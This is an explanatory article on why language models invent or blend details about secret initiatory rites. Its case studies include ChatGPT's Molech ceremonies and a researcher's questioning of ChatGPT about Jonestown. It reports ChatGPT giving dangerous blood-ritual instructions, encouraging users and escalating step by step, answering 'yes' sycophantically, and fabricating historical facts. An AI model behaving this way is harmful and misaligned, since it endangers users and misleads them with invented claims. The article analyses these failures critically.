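# Invented and outdated accounts of secret rites by language models

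## What makes an account of a secret rite hard to verify

Many religious bodies, fraternal orders and indigenous communities admit people to a group or a rank through an initiatory rite, a ceremony whose content the participants promise not to disclose. Curious outsiders have long relied on leaks, exposés, court files and a modest amount of scholarship. They can now also ask a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and get a fluent description within seconds. The description may be correct, but it is hard to verify because the people who could judge it have promised to keep quiet.

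### One question, three wrong answers

A hypothetical fraternal order has a short admission ceremony. An opponent attacked the order in a lurid pamphlet in 1920, and the order replaced its old oath with a new lecture in 1990. Someone now asks a chatbot what happens at the initiation.

A chatbot asked about a secret rite might say that candidates pass through seven gates and drink from a silver cup, although neither detail appears in the ceremony or in anything written about it. When a model produces fluent, specific and false detail without a source, this is called confabulation or, in most of the technical literature, hallucination. Precise details make an invented ceremony look researched. Shao (2025) suggests in *New sources of inaccuracy* that fluency and an authoritative tone may make such text persuasive, but adds that this idea still needs empirical testing.

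A composite account joins details from different versions of a rite and matches none of them. For example, a chatbot might put an old oath and a new lecture into one ceremony. Both details are genuine, but no candidate ever went through a ceremony that included both. Often one of the details comes from a superseded version, which the group once used but has since replaced. Composites tend to pass a casual check because a reader who looks up each detail will find a respectable source for it.

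Finally, the chatbot might state as fact the pamphlet's charge that candidates swear to shield one another from the police. This claim has a source, but the pamphlet is an exposure, a published text that claims to reveal a secret rite, and exposures may be accurate, altered or forged. It is also a hostile source, an account by an opponent of the group, which may still be accurate. The chatbot can use the pamphlet, but changing "an opponent alleged" to "members swear" is a mistake even if the charge later proves true, because the answer overstates how much anyone outside the order knows.

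### Accuracy and permission

A chatbot might instead describe the current ceremony correctly, using a text that a member leaked last year. The answer would be accurate but would break a confidence, and whether the chatbot should give it is an ethical question. The subtitle of Hugh Urban's article *The torment of secrecy* (1998) refers to both "ethical and epistemological problems" in the study of esoteric traditions.

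*Conserving the ‘Container’ of Tantric Secrecy* draws on interviews with Western followers of Śākta Tantra, a goddess-centred tradition. They believe secrecy protects initiates and outsiders, keeps the practitioner's relationship with the deity intimate, and is necessary for the bond between teacher and student on which the practice depends. These reasons don't depend on whether a published description is wrong, and a correct leak would presumably trouble them more than a garbled one.

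People who confuse the two questions draw bad inferences. A group's anger at a description does not show that the description is true, since groups also resent slander. A chatbot may refuse to describe restricted knowledge, which is knowledge that a community's own rules reserve for certain people by initiation, sex, age or kinship. That refusal does not show that the model could have described it. Refusal on grounds of respect differs from abstention, which is a model's statement that it does not know, given in place of an answer.

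### How a model arrives at an answer

A model acquires most of its factual content in pretraining. The developer's software has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more probable. The finished model consists of those numbers and contains no documents to consult.

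How well a language model learns a fact depends on how often the fact appears in its training text. Facts that appear rarely are called long-tail facts. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write that if a fact *f* appears in the training text with probability *p*(*f*), the expected adjustment it causes to the model is proportional to *p*(*f*). Later adjustments from more common material can overwrite the little that the model learned from a rare fact. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models still did markedly worse on rare facts than on common ones.

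Models usually fill the gap with the typical case. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a person born in eighteenth-century France, for whom "peasant" is a safer prediction than anything true of that individual. By the same logic, a model would tend to add a blindfold, an oath and a candle to its account of a little-known initiation, because initiations in general have them. Models also add details from related subjects. According to *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering questions about rarely mentioned entities, models are prone to mix rare facts with more popular ones, and Badhe and colleagues report that models frequently conflate the histories of distinct indigenous peoples.

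A model can also produce a composite account when a rite has changed over time. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, list contradictory sources and outdated facts among the causes of error. A revised ceremony creates both problems because the training text contains descriptions of the old and new forms, often without dates.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) observes that models learn correct and incorrect associations alike during pretraining, which has no inherent process for telling them apart. Alansari and Luqman use the term "imitative falsehoods" for popular errors that a model reproduces, such as the belief that Edison alone invented the light bulb. Secret rites are vulnerable to this problem because the ceremony itself may rarely be described in the training data, while a scandalous claim about it is common, having been copied from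 book to book and then from website to website.

After pretraining, people or other programs rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The surveys emphasise different effects of this training on answers about obscure subjects. Alansari and Luqman warn that raters' preference for coherence and confidence can push a model towards definite answers that it has no basis for. Badhe and colleagues describe models that learn to hedge, abstain or retreat into generic prose. Both effects are plausible, depending on which answers get high ratings. However, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most standard tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score.

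Measurements support the view that models differ in how often they invent answers. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains more than 60,000 names of things that do not exist, made by recombining parts of real names and discarding any result that occurred in a corpus of over 2.3 trillion tokens. It counted any reply other than an abstention as a hallucination. Among six widely used small models, the hallucination rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Since the names were equally fictitious for all six, rarity cannot explain the spread. However, the models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on real ones.

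The wording of the question also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model from Google, failed to abstain in 2.8% of cases when asked whether an invented term existed, and in 35.0% when asked what the term meant. A question about what happens on the second night of an initiation likewise assumes that there is a second night.

Jung and Gonen also tested real but rare concepts. Across models and types of question, abstention on rare concepts correlated strongly with abstention on invented ones (0.755) and much more weakly with abstention on common ones (0.322). The benchmark is therefore a reasonable, though indirect, test of how models handle thinly recorded subjects. Its closest category to an initiatory rite is the invented holiday, such as "Octave of Florian". The newest models it tested date from 2025, so its percentages are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

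Many chatbots now use retrieval, which means searching documents when a user asks a question and answering from the results. Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helped commercial chatbots to abstain on invented concepts, probably because no page matched. But a search for a secret rite seldom comes back empty. It returns whatever people chose to publish, which may well be an exposure or a forum thread about one. Badhe and colleagues add that search systems can favour popular material and that models have difficulty with conflicting documents. Chatbots can also present jokes as fact. Shao recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview did this with an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

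Shao distinguishes subjects on which humans lack reliable knowledge from subjects on which the knowledge exists but the model cannot access it. Secret rites belong to the second group because they are deliberately kept from outsiders. Even if thousands of people know the answer, a model's best reply may still be to abstain.

### The kinds of source

What a model can learn about a rite depends on who wrote about it, and almost everyone who did had a purpose.

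| Kind of source | Who makes it | Why | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official partial disclosure | The body itself | To prepare candidates, reassure families, answer rumours | Omits the reserved parts, and often what changed and when |
| Leaked text | An insider copies an internal document; someone else may publish it | Protest, warning, money, curiosity | Lacks the spoken explanation; may be undated, miscopied or superseded |
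| Exposure | An opponent, a defector or a commercial publisher | Hostility, profit, sometimes conscience | Embellishes, or presents one place and year as the practice of the whole group |
| Former member's testimony | Someone who went through the rite and left | To warn others, seek redress or explain a departure | Memory fades; the account covers one rank and period; later anger or regret colours it |
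| Ethnography | A researcher who observes or interviews participants | Scholarship | Covers one community at one time; hosts withhold things, and the researcher may have promised to do so too |
| Court record | Parties, witnesses and lawyers | To win or settle a dispute | Contains only what the dispute required; filing a document does not authenticate it |
| Forgery | A person who invents a text and gives it a false author or origin | Money, mischief, to discredit the group | False at the core, with enough genuine detail to pass |

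Even an authentic leaked text can mislead. *I Am Afraid of Telling You This, Lest You'd Be Scared Shitless!*, a study of esoteric traditions in Bengal, stresses that Tantric writings are not self-explanatory and that oral commentary carries more authority than the manuscripts. A model trained only on the manuscripts lacks the commentary that tells an initiate what to do with them.

The kinds also become harder to tell apart as a text spreads. The Center for the Study of World Religions' *Secrecy* (2026), an entry in a Harvard reference series, traces the confidential upper-level materials of the Church of Scientology from the court record in the case of Steven Fishman, a former member, to major newspapers and then to the internet. A model may be trained on copies from all these places, and the repetition will reinforce the text as though several witnesses had agreed. Only the text's provenance,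 the record of where it came from, who held it and how it reached the public, shows that the copies have a single origin.

### Why asking those who know does not settle it

An account of a secret rite is hard to verify because the group's rules may forbid insiders, the people entitled to know the rite, to confirm or correct it. Correcting an account is harder than confirming it, because a member who reads about the silver cup cannot say what candidates really do without disclosing part of the rite. Even a plain "no" reveals something, since an outsider could keep guessing and note whatever the member doesn't deny. A careful insider therefore responds to true and false descriptions with the same silence, which is not evidence for or against either.

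*Beyond the Secret*, a study of a Tibetan Buddhist ritual in exile, describes how the ethnographer directly asked the Ven. Tenzin Gaphel, a monk of the Nechung monastery, what the secret was. The monk replied, with a slight chortle, that it was something one may not speak about.

An institution's statements can also be accurate but too vague to help verify an account. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2020) announced changes to its temple endowment, a ceremony in which members make covenants, and asked members and friends not to speculate about the changes or discuss them in public. Outsiders learn from this that older descriptions are out of date, but not what changed. In an earlier announcement, *First Presidency Statement on Temples*, the church said only that details of temple work had been "adjusted periodically". When the Daily Herald covered that statement in *LDS Church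 reportedly makes adjustments to temple endowment ceremony*, it found widespread news of changes on social media, but most posts only urged eligible members to experience the differences for themselves.

Insiders who talk are a biased sample. Some have left in anger, and others have an interest in making the secret sound grand. The Center for the Study of World Religions calls the active promotion of a secret's reputation "secretism", a term it borrows from the historian Paul Christopher Johnson. It gives the example of Helena Blavatsky, co-founder of the Theosophical Society, who told readers of *The Secret Doctrine* that she was giving them only portions of an ancient text. False accounts also go uncorrected, and Badhe and colleagues warn that model-written text on the web can enter the training data of later models and replace rare facts with generic approximations.

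Seven cases illustrate these difficulties. In a recorded conversation in July 2025, ChatGPT invented ceremonies for Molech, a god whose worship the Hebrew Bible condemns. In another, about Peoples Temple, the movement that ended in mass death at Jonestown in 1978, the questioner was a specialist who could recognise a wrong answer. Two conversations cannot establish how often models err, so the third case is a group of benchmarks on religious law, doctrine and history, which score answers against a key. The other four cases concern the written record from which models learn. The Latter-day Saint endowment has been revised several times, so an account of it can combine details from different versions. Exposures, local variants and an outright hoax have all circulated under the name of Freemasonry. Scientology's confidential levels show that a text can be authentic whether or not anyone had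 permission to publish it. In the Hindmarsh Island dispute in South Australia, over secret knowledge held by Aboriginal women, the authorities demanded an answer from insiders, who disagreed with one another.

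## ChatGPT's Molech ceremonies of July 2025

In 2025 a man who had been watching a show that mentioned Molech asked ChatGPT for cultural background. It gave him a ritual offering to the god, which alarmed him, and he contacted The Atlantic. The magazine's *ChatGPT Gave Instructions for Murder, Self-Mutilation, and Devil Worship* (2025), by the journalist Lila Shroff, recounts what happened when she and two colleagues tried to get similar results.

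They succeeded repeatedly, in separate chats and on both free and paid versions of ChatGPT. The conversations began blandly with questions about demons and devils, such as a greeting and a request to learn more about Molech. Shroff then asked for help creating a ritual offering, and ChatGPT listed jewellery, hair clippings and a drop of blood. When she chose blood and asked how to do it, ChatGPT gave her dangerous instructions and encouraged her to continue.

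The ceremonies became more elaborate as the conversations went on. In one chat, ChatGPT wrote hundreds of words about "The Gate of the Devourer", a several-day "deep magic" experience with repeated fasts. It called a blood ritual "The Rite of the Edge". It also wrote chants, a three-stanza invocation to the devil, a plan for an altar and directions for sacrificing large animals. It offered printable PDFs with altar layouts, templates for magical symbols and a "priestly vow scroll", and told users to type a set phrase to receive the next item. When one journalist wrote that this was more encouraging than a Google search, ChatGPT replied that Google gives information, whereas "This is initiation."

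Four people got such answers, so a fluke is unlikely, but we can't tell from this how often ordinary users would get them. Shroff did not name the underlying model. She also printed extracts instead of full transcripts, so readers can't tell how many messages came between the first question and the first ceremony.

Shroff sent OpenAI portions of the conversations and asked for an interview, which the company declined. Shroff later updated the article with an emailed statement from Taya Christianson, an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that some conversations start out "benign or exploratory" but can quickly move into more sensitive territory, and that the company was working on the problem. Christianson did not address whether the ceremonies had any historical basis. A later general statement from OpenAI, *Our commitment to community safety*, similarly says that a single message in a long conversation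 may seem harmless although the pattern around it is worrying. It adds that OpenAI had strengthened ChatGPT's ability to recognise such patterns.

### What survives of Molech's worship

These ceremonies are hard to compare with the ancient ones, about which little is known. The Hebrew Bible mentions Molech mainly to condemn his worship. StudyLight, a Bible reference site, lists Leviticus 18:21 and 20:3–5, 2 Kings 23:10 and Jeremiah 32:35 among the relevant passages. These hostile accounts accuse Israelites of making children "pass through the fire", and 2 Kings places the practice at Topheth, in the Valley of Hinnom beside Jerusalem. They contain no prayers and don't describe who officiated or the order of the rites.

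Scholars disagree on what the phrase about fire means. *Pochodzenie i natura kultu Molocha* (2009), a Polish study of the cult's origin and nature, quotes H. F. Fuhs, who took the phrase to mean a consecration associated with magic. It contrasts this with John Day's view that the phrase means sacrifice.

The name is just as uncertain. Scribes originally wrote Hebrew without vowels, and the consonants *mlk* also spell the word for "king". StudyLight summarises one theory that scribes combined those consonants with the vowels of the word for "shame" to insult a foreign god. Other scholars reject this and think the traditional vowels, or something close to them, are original.

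In 1935 the German scholar Otto Eissfeldt proposed that there had never been a god called Molech. He based this on inscriptions in Punic, the form of Phoenician spoken at Carthage and in its territories, where *mlk* is a term for a kind of sacrifice. For example, the inscription on a stone found near Mdina in Malta in 1816 opens with the words for "stele" and *mlk*, then names the god Baal Hammon as the recipient, so *mlk* presumably describes the offering. Eissfeldt read the Hebrew word in the same way, so that a child given "to Molech" was a child given "as a *molk*". According to Patheos' *Child Sacrifice, A Traditional Religious Practice in Ancient Israel?*, his thesis won many adherents, and many scholars still accept it.

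The main objection to reading "Molech" as a type of sacrifice comes from Leviticus 20:5, which condemns people who "commit whoredom with Molech". The Bible usually uses this language about rival gods, and it seems odd when applied to a sacrifice. But Judges 8:27 uses the same idiom about an object, the ephod that Gideon made, so the objection is not decisive.

George Heider used texts from Ebla, Mari and Ugarit, three ancient cities in Syria, to defend the existence of the god in 1985. Day also argued for the god's existence in 1989. According to New World Encyclopedia, he equated Malik, a god who appears in Ugaritic charms against snakes, with Nergal, the Mesopotamian god of the underworld. This would fit Isaiah 57:9, which associates Molech with a journey to Sheol, the realm of the dead. But the Ugaritic script often leaves out vowels, so a reader cannot always tell the god's name from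 the word for "king".

*Biblical Molek Reassessed*, a critique of Heider's book, suggests a middle position, that *mlk* had a more complicated history and may have meant both a child sacrifice and a god. Scholars were still arguing decades later, when Frendo (2016) reexamined the biblical texts in *Burning Issues* to ask whether Israelites really burned children.

Frendo connected his question to a renewed debate about Carthage. Archaeologists have excavated burial grounds there and at other Punic sites in Sicily, Sardinia and North Africa, where urns hold the burnt remains of infants. Many scholars see these as evidence of sacrifice, but others have argued that the sites were cemeteries for children who had died naturally. The bones can show how old the infants were and that they were burned, and inscriptions can record dedications, but neither preserves the words spoken at a ceremony.

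No liturgy for Molech survives, whichever theory is right, so ChatGPT could not have recovered an authentic ceremony from its training data. If Eissfeldt was correct, Molech was not even a god. The Ugaritic charms come closest to ritual texts, but they deal with snakes and call on other gods as well. There are also no living insiders who could correct ChatGPT's version, as there would be with an existing order.

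### Composing a ritual and describing one

Shroff had asked ChatGPT to help *create* an offering, a request that has no true or false answer. A ceremony written to order becomes a falsehood only when someone presents it as a rite that people actually performed. None of the passages Shroff quoted claims that ancient worshippers passed through "The Gate of the Devourer". The chats are therefore weak evidence of confabulation, although they are alarming for safety reasons. The Peoples Temple conversation, in which a factual question received an invented answer, is a clearer case.

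The distinction blurs because a chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. *The Xeno Sutra* (Shanahan, Das and Thurman, 2025) suggests thinking of this as role play. A chatbot plays a helpful assistant by default, but suitable prompts can lead it to play a guru or a figure from mythology. Once a conversation contains a page of ritual, the chatbot is likely to produce more, and it may answer a factual question in the guru's voice.

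One of Shroff's colleagues asked ChatGPT whether Molech is related to the Christian idea of Satan. ChatGPT answered "Yes" and explained at length. A careful reply would have been that later Christian tradition often treated Moloch as a demon, and that Milton made him a warrior among the rebel angels in *Paradise Lost*, but that the biblical passages about Molech do not mention Satan. ChatGPT then offered to write a full ritual script based on "this theology and your previous requests", without showing the user where explanation ended and performance began.

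Two habits of chatbots make the slide easier. Shanahan and colleagues warn of sycophancy, a tendency to please the user that often results from the developers' later training. A sycophantic chatbot may help a user believe in a divine message if they already want to. ChatGPT also kept proposing the next step, so a person who asked one question and accepted every offer could end up with a complete set of ceremonies without ever deciding to ask for one.

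People retelling the story can leave out the user's request. Landymore wrote in *ChatGPT Caught Encouraging Bloody Ritual for Molech, Demon of Child Sacrifice*, an article for the technology site Futurism, that expressing an interest in Molech was enough to get ChatGPT started in most cases. His article mentions Shroff's request for an offering, but it later refers to ChatGPT "describing mythologies" such as "The Gate of the Devourer". A reader who saw only that phrase could take the title for ancient mythology. A screenshot that left out the user's request could give the same impression.

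### Did the language come from *Warhammer 40,000*?

Louise Matsakis argued in Wired in 2025 that the language came from *Warhammer 40,000*, a science-fiction war game with a large body of novels, rulebooks and fan writing. This is reasonable, because game lore contains far more invented ritual than any ancient source on Molech, and a model learns from fiction in the same way as from scholarship. However, some of the matches are better than others.

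| In ChatGPT's answers | In *Warhammer 40,000* | Where else it occurs | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "Molech" | A planet in the novel *Vengeful Spirit* | English Bibles; the journalists also typed it first | Close in spelling |
| A gate | A gate on that planet leads to the realm of the Chaos gods | Stories of the underworld in many cultures | Close |
| A devourer | "The Great Devourer" is a name for an alien swarm, the Tyranids | Myths and horror fiction, including the Egyptian "devourer of the dead" | One word, in another part of the lore |
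| Blood offerings | Followers of Khorne, a blood god, make them | Accounts of ancient sacrifice; occult writing | Close but common |
| Printable PDFs | Players circulate rules as PDFs | ChatGPT offers files on many subjects | Weak |
| Molech as a god who receives offerings | Molech is a place | Leviticus; *Paradise Lost* | Failed |
| Satan and an inverted cross | The Chaos gods fill the role of the devil | Modern Satanism; horror films | Failed |

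The planet and its gate are the best evidence for Matsakis's explanation. The spelling "Molech" also supports it slightly, because Milton, *Dungeons & Dragons* and the *Mortal Kombat* games all use "Moloch". But the journalists chose "Molech", which is also the usual spelling in English Bibles.

A shared word is evidence for a source only to the extent that the word would be less likely without that source. If *W* is the hypothesis that Warhammer texts shaped the answer and *E* is the match, the strength of the evidence is the ratio *P*(*E* | *W*) / *P*(*E* | not *W*). Blood would probably appear in an offering to a god of child sacrifice even if the model had never processed a Warhammer novel, so the ratio for that match is close to 1. The combination of Molech, a gate and a devourer has a higher ratio, though nobody can put a reliable number on it. Finding one of the two full titles in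 a Warhammer text older than the conversations would be much stronger evidence than any of the single words.

The game's writers, Milton, occult authors and the designers of other games all borrowed names from the Bible, so two texts can also resemble each other because both drew on Leviticus. A language model blends many texts, and its output may have no single source. For example, Warhammer could have contributed to "The Gate of the Devourer" while modern Satanism supplied the altar.

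Shroff supposed that ChatGPT had learned from online material about demonic rites, which is plausible but equally unproven. Her other observation holds whichever source was involved. She pointed out that readers on Wikipedia or YouTube can interpret material in the context of the site where it appears. A chatbot's answer lacks that context, so game lore and scholarship look alike to the user.

### How tracing works on an open model

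Researchers can sometimes search a model's training data directly, which is better than comparing vocabulary. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that searches all of the data for exact copies of passages in the model's answers. It works with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes both the models and their training data. The largest model's data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

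Searching for each run of consecutive tokens separately would be impractical, because an answer of 458 tokens, the average in their test, contains about 105,000 runs, and each would require a pass through the whole collection. Liu and colleagues instead prepare a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To trace an answer, the program starts at each token and finds where the rest of the answer would belong in the list. The longest match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries, because sorting groups texts that begin the same way. The work grows in proportion to *L* log *N*, where *L* is the length of the answer and *N* the size of the training data.

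The program discards any match contained in a longer one. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each remaining match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, since these tend to be long or unusual. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens. For each match, it retrieves up to ten training documents and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the conversation. The search and retrieval take about four and a half seconds.

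*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the result with a short biography of Celine Dion. The matches are separate fragments of the biography, including a run of words with her birthplace and another about her Eurovision win. In an example from Liu and colleagues that is closer to the Molech case, an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the program matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The fan fiction is still only a possible source, and Liu and colleagues caution that a retrieved document should not be treated as a cause of the answer or as support for it.

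A search that finds no match is weak evidence that a model had no source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which renaming some elements of computer code broke long matches into short pieces that many documents shared. The tracing tool OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens but fell far behind another method on passages longer than 15. By analogy, if a model changed "Gate of the Eater" to "Gate of the Devourer", a search could miss the source.

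Verbatim copying may also be rare. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the same method on an OLMo model's answers to moral questions and found little overlap with the training text. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its final decisions. The result may not hold for ritual prose, but it is a reason not to expect a traceable source for every phrase.

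Outsiders cannot run this test on ChatGPT because OpenAI does not publish its training data. Liu and colleagues note that any provider with full access to a model's data could offer such tracing. Until OpenAI does, outsiders can only search the public web, and a Warhammer novel may be in the training data but not on the open web, or the reverse.

Web searches for a phrase's source also become less useful with time. On 1 July 2025, Shanahan and colleagues searched Google for 27 striking phrases from a text ChatGPT wrote and found no results for 21 of them. For one phrase, "hush that outlives", all seven results were newer than the release of the model that wrote it. They suspect that the same model may have produced some of those pages. A search for "The Gate of the Devourer" now has a similar problem, because news coverage of Shroff's article contains the phrase, and only texts from before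 the conversations could be sources.

### Inventions with a label

Shanahan and colleagues searched for the text of the *Xeno Sutra*, an imitation of Buddhist scripture. Shanahan produced it in April 2025 with ChatGPT o3, in a conversation of 29 turns and about 13,700 words. He opened with the philosophy of mind, moved on to role play, and invited the model to play the conscious being it wanted to become. He then had it imagine meeting Maitreya, the future Buddha, and asked it to recite a message of "alien beauty" that no living human could fully understand. The model wrote twelve verses. The Molech ceremonies came about in much the same way, as the journalists' chats moved from background to ceremony.

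Shanahan and colleagues told readers how their sutra was made, whereas the hoaxers who forged Masonic exposures deliberately hid the forgery. They call the sutra a fictional construct and include the transcript. They also disclose that they generated four versions, chose the most striking, and could as easily have generated four hundred. They argue that the verses have meaning and value, but do not claim that the text qualifies as a sutra in any traditional sense. Their case is easier to make in Buddhism than in some other religions, because Tibetan tradition accepts "revealed treasures", teachings that come to light long after the Buddha's time. A reader may still find their interpretation generous, but nobody who reads their paper will mistake the verses for an ancient text.

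*Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious use of labelled invention. It builds on the work of Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of slavery who writes stories about lives that archives left out and doesn't present them as established fact. The paper asks whether a language model could suggest how to fill such gaps, as long as the surviving evidence limits its guesses and scholars treat them as guesses.

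To test this, they needed gaps with known answers. They took a collection of Black writing, much of it little circulated, searched OLMo's open training data for its sentences, and discarded the 21% of documents that appeared to be in that data. From the rest they built timelines for 156 obscure people, hid one event at a time, and asked models to guess it from the surrounding events. Another program judged whether each guess was similar enough to the hidden event.

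Most models scored below 50%. The best result, 59.7%, came from GPT-5-chat when the prompt also specified what type of event was missing. Models did best on people's roles (44.8% on average) and worst on their thoughts and opinions (24.9%). These figures probably overstate factual accuracy, because the judging program mainly checks a story's structure, which a guess can get right even when its details are wrong.

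A model would have much less to work with in reconstructing a Molech ceremony. Sui and colleagues gave their model a dated sequence of documented events with one missing, whereas the sources on Molech amount to a few condemnations and a disputed word. Sui and colleagues could also compare each guess with the event they had hidden, but nobody has a liturgy of Molech to compare with ChatGPT's version.

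## A Peoples Temple researcher questions ChatGPT

Anyone can check ChatGPT's claims about Peoples Temple against records that are now public, whereas nobody can check its Molech ceremonies against real ones. The Peoples Temple case involves no secret rite, but the Temple had much in common with a secretive order: it was closed to outsiders, widely despised and the subject of much sensational writing. On 18 November 1978, 918 people died in murders and suicides at the Temple's Jonestown settlement in Guyana, at a nearby airstrip and at the Temple's house in Georgetown, the capital. The dead included Leo Ryan, a US congressman who had come to investigate reports of abuse. While investigating his killing, the FBI obtained tapes of meetings led by Jim Jones, the Temple's founder. The Jonestown Institute publishes them with dates, transcripts and summaries on a website hosted by San Diego State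 University.

In 2025 Casey Strain, who writes for The Jonestown Institute's journal, posed as a high-school student and asked ChatGPT fifteen questions. He published the exchange in the Institute's *AI Creates New Jonestown Fictions*.

### The escape of October 1978

Strain began with general questions, and ChatGPT's answers were mostly sound. It described a frightening, authoritarian community and listed Wikipedia and Britannica as sources. It did worse when he asked for details. When he asked how many people had tried to run away before 18 November, ChatGPT replied that the number was hard to determine but mentioned a group of about 15 who had tried days before the deaths. He then asked whether there had been an escape attempt in October. ChatGPT said that about 15 members had fled into the jungle that month and ended up back in Jonestown. It said one of them was Patricia Parks, "who later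 spoke about her experiences".

Parks had no chance to speak about anything. She left Jonestown with Ryan on 18 November, and Temple gunmen shot her dead as she boarded a plane.

The story of the 15 may be based on a real event. Strain thought of eleven people who escaped by saying they were going on a picnic, and CNN's *Survivors of the Jonestown tragedy* also counts eleven who fled. Parks, however, was in the group that left with Ryan. If the model drew on both events, it produced something like a composite account that moved real people back a month and changed what happened to them.

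Strain's correction is also wrong. He writes that no escape attempt took place in October 1978, only a community meeting on the subject. Fielding McGehee, who summarises the tapes for the Institute, describes several recordings that contradict this. According to his *Q380 Summary*, Jones confronted two young men on 14 October over an attempted escape and an attempted suicide, and called it insane to run away three times in a jungle. On a tape from around 16 October, McGehee writes, Jones announced that he was calling in the police and the military because someone had run away. The *Q265 Summary* mentions "a number of runaways" by 17 October. A week later, according to the *Q211 Summary*, Jones was increasing the guard and telling the guards that a shot in the legs would be fine.

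ChatGPT's "yes" was therefore correct, but none of these summaries supports the details that followed. A reader who accepted Strain's correction would reject the invented escape but wrongly believe that nobody ran.

Strain had hoped that ChatGPT would mention Thom Bogue, a young man who did try to escape, but it never mentioned his attempt. McGehee summarises a tape from November 1977, a date Bogue verified, on which Bogue and Brian Davis face the community after slipping away at night with stolen flashlights and matches. One had planned to reach Venezuela and the other to live beside a river and eat fish. The tape was among 53 that were not initially public, but the Institute posted it in 2003.

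### Timothy Stoen and the "Red Brigade"

Strain next asked whether anyone had died at Jonestown before the final day. ChatGPT described John Victor Stoen as a member reported missing in 1977. He was in fact a child at the centre of a custody battle between Jones and the boy's parents, Timothy and Grace Stoen, all of whom knew he was in Jonestown. When Strain asked how many people had died, ChatGPT wrote that Timothy Stoen had died in 1977 "under circumstances that raised concerns among some members".

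In The Jonestown Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Depictions of Jonestown* (2025), Rebecca Moore, a scholar of religion who co-manages the website, says that Timothy Stoen was alive and well in 2025. The tapes also rule out a death in 1977, because Jones was still telling his followers in October 1978 that Stoen was the "class enemy". ChatGPT had used the surname and the year in its previous answer, about the son. Since it generates each word from the preceding text, it may have attached them to a death when asked about deaths, but this is only a guess.

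Alansari and Luqman distinguish answers that contradict known facts from fabrications that nobody can verify. ChatGPT's claim that Stoen died is a contradiction because his later life is on record. If ChatGPT had invented the death of an officer in a secretive order, outsiders might never find out that the claim was false.

ChatGPT also claimed the number of earlier deaths was hard to establish. Strain objects that it is well documented and calls the suggestion of violence "absolutely absurd". He is mostly right about the number. The Jonestown Institute's *Who Died in Jonestown Before 18 November 1978?* counts eight natural deaths from August 1977 onwards, those of seven people aged 63 to 78 and a baby who lived for 18 days. McGehee's summary of the 17 October tape gives six. The Jonestown Institute also reproduces a US Embassy cable that lists six, but the cable covers only deaths the embassy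 had heard about. If McGehee's six comes from the cable, the two are not independent sources.

Strain is less convincing on violence. None of the eight died violently, but in an FBI interview published by The Jonestown Institute, Edith Bogue, Thom's mother, described guards armed with shotguns and rifles whose job was to prevent escapes. On the 1977 tape, she apparently slaps her son in front of the community.

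He then asked about Joseph Mazor, a private detective who worked for the Temple's opponents and later seemed to change sides. ChatGPT wrongly described Mazor as a former member and financial adviser.

Strain next asked, "Who were the Red Brigade in Jonestown?" ChatGPT described an armed security group of 30 to 40 loyal members. When he pressed it for names, it gave Temple spokesman Mike Prokes; Marceline Jones, the leader's wife; and Timothy Stoen, though it added that Stoen was not a member. Strain considers these three the least likely candidates and complains that ChatGPT left out the real ones.

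The Jonestown Institute publishes better names in a list of 67 people, 43 of whom survivors identified to the FBI as members of the security force. The Institute warns that some of this is hearsay. FBI agents also asked the survivors about the fate of "30-40 individuals", the same range that ChatGPT gave, though the match may be a coincidence.

Whether the group called itself "Red Brigade" is less clear. The Institute's introduction to its list does not use the name. Beck's (2008) list of Jonestown's work groups includes Internal Surveillance Security, a Search and Apprehend Team and a "New Brigade". Tropp used "Red Brigade" for the Italian militants in a test paper written at Jonestown (*Other Writings of Richard Tropp*). In questioning ChatGPT, Strain took for granted that the group existed under that name, and ChatGPT supplied a size and a membership for it.

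ChatGPT said that the Guyana Defence Force had visited Jonestown over possible human rights abuses and had reported its concerns to the US government. Strain says that no such visit took place, but the records cannot settle this disagreement. On the October tapes, Jones boasts that the Force's commander is a friend who does not mind if guards shoot runaways in the legs. This fits poorly with ChatGPT's claim that the Force was concerned about abuses, but it does not prove that no soldier ever came.

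### Ten questions answered "yes"

Ten of Strain's fifteen questions were yes-or-no questions, and ChatGPT began all ten answers with "Yes". Several of those answers were right, but answering "Yes" every time doesn't help a reader tell true claims from false ones. Apart from the disputed questions about the Defence Force, Strain asked nothing to which the correct answer was plainly "no", so his test cannot show whether ChatGPT would have answered "no" when it should.

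Some of his questions also contained a false premise. "Were any of those 15 people identified?" assumes that there were 15 people. That premise came from ChatGPT, and Strain, playing the student, repeated it. A real student would probably have done the same, and each answer would have made the escape seem better established. Jung and Gonen found a related effect with invented terms. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse on questions that assumed the term was real.

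The test was also limited to one conversation by one user. A second run might have produced a different number of runaways, or none, and comparing repeated answers is one way to detect an invention. Strain reached ChatGPT through the search engine DuckDuckGo and did not name the model version, so nobody can repeat the test on the same system.

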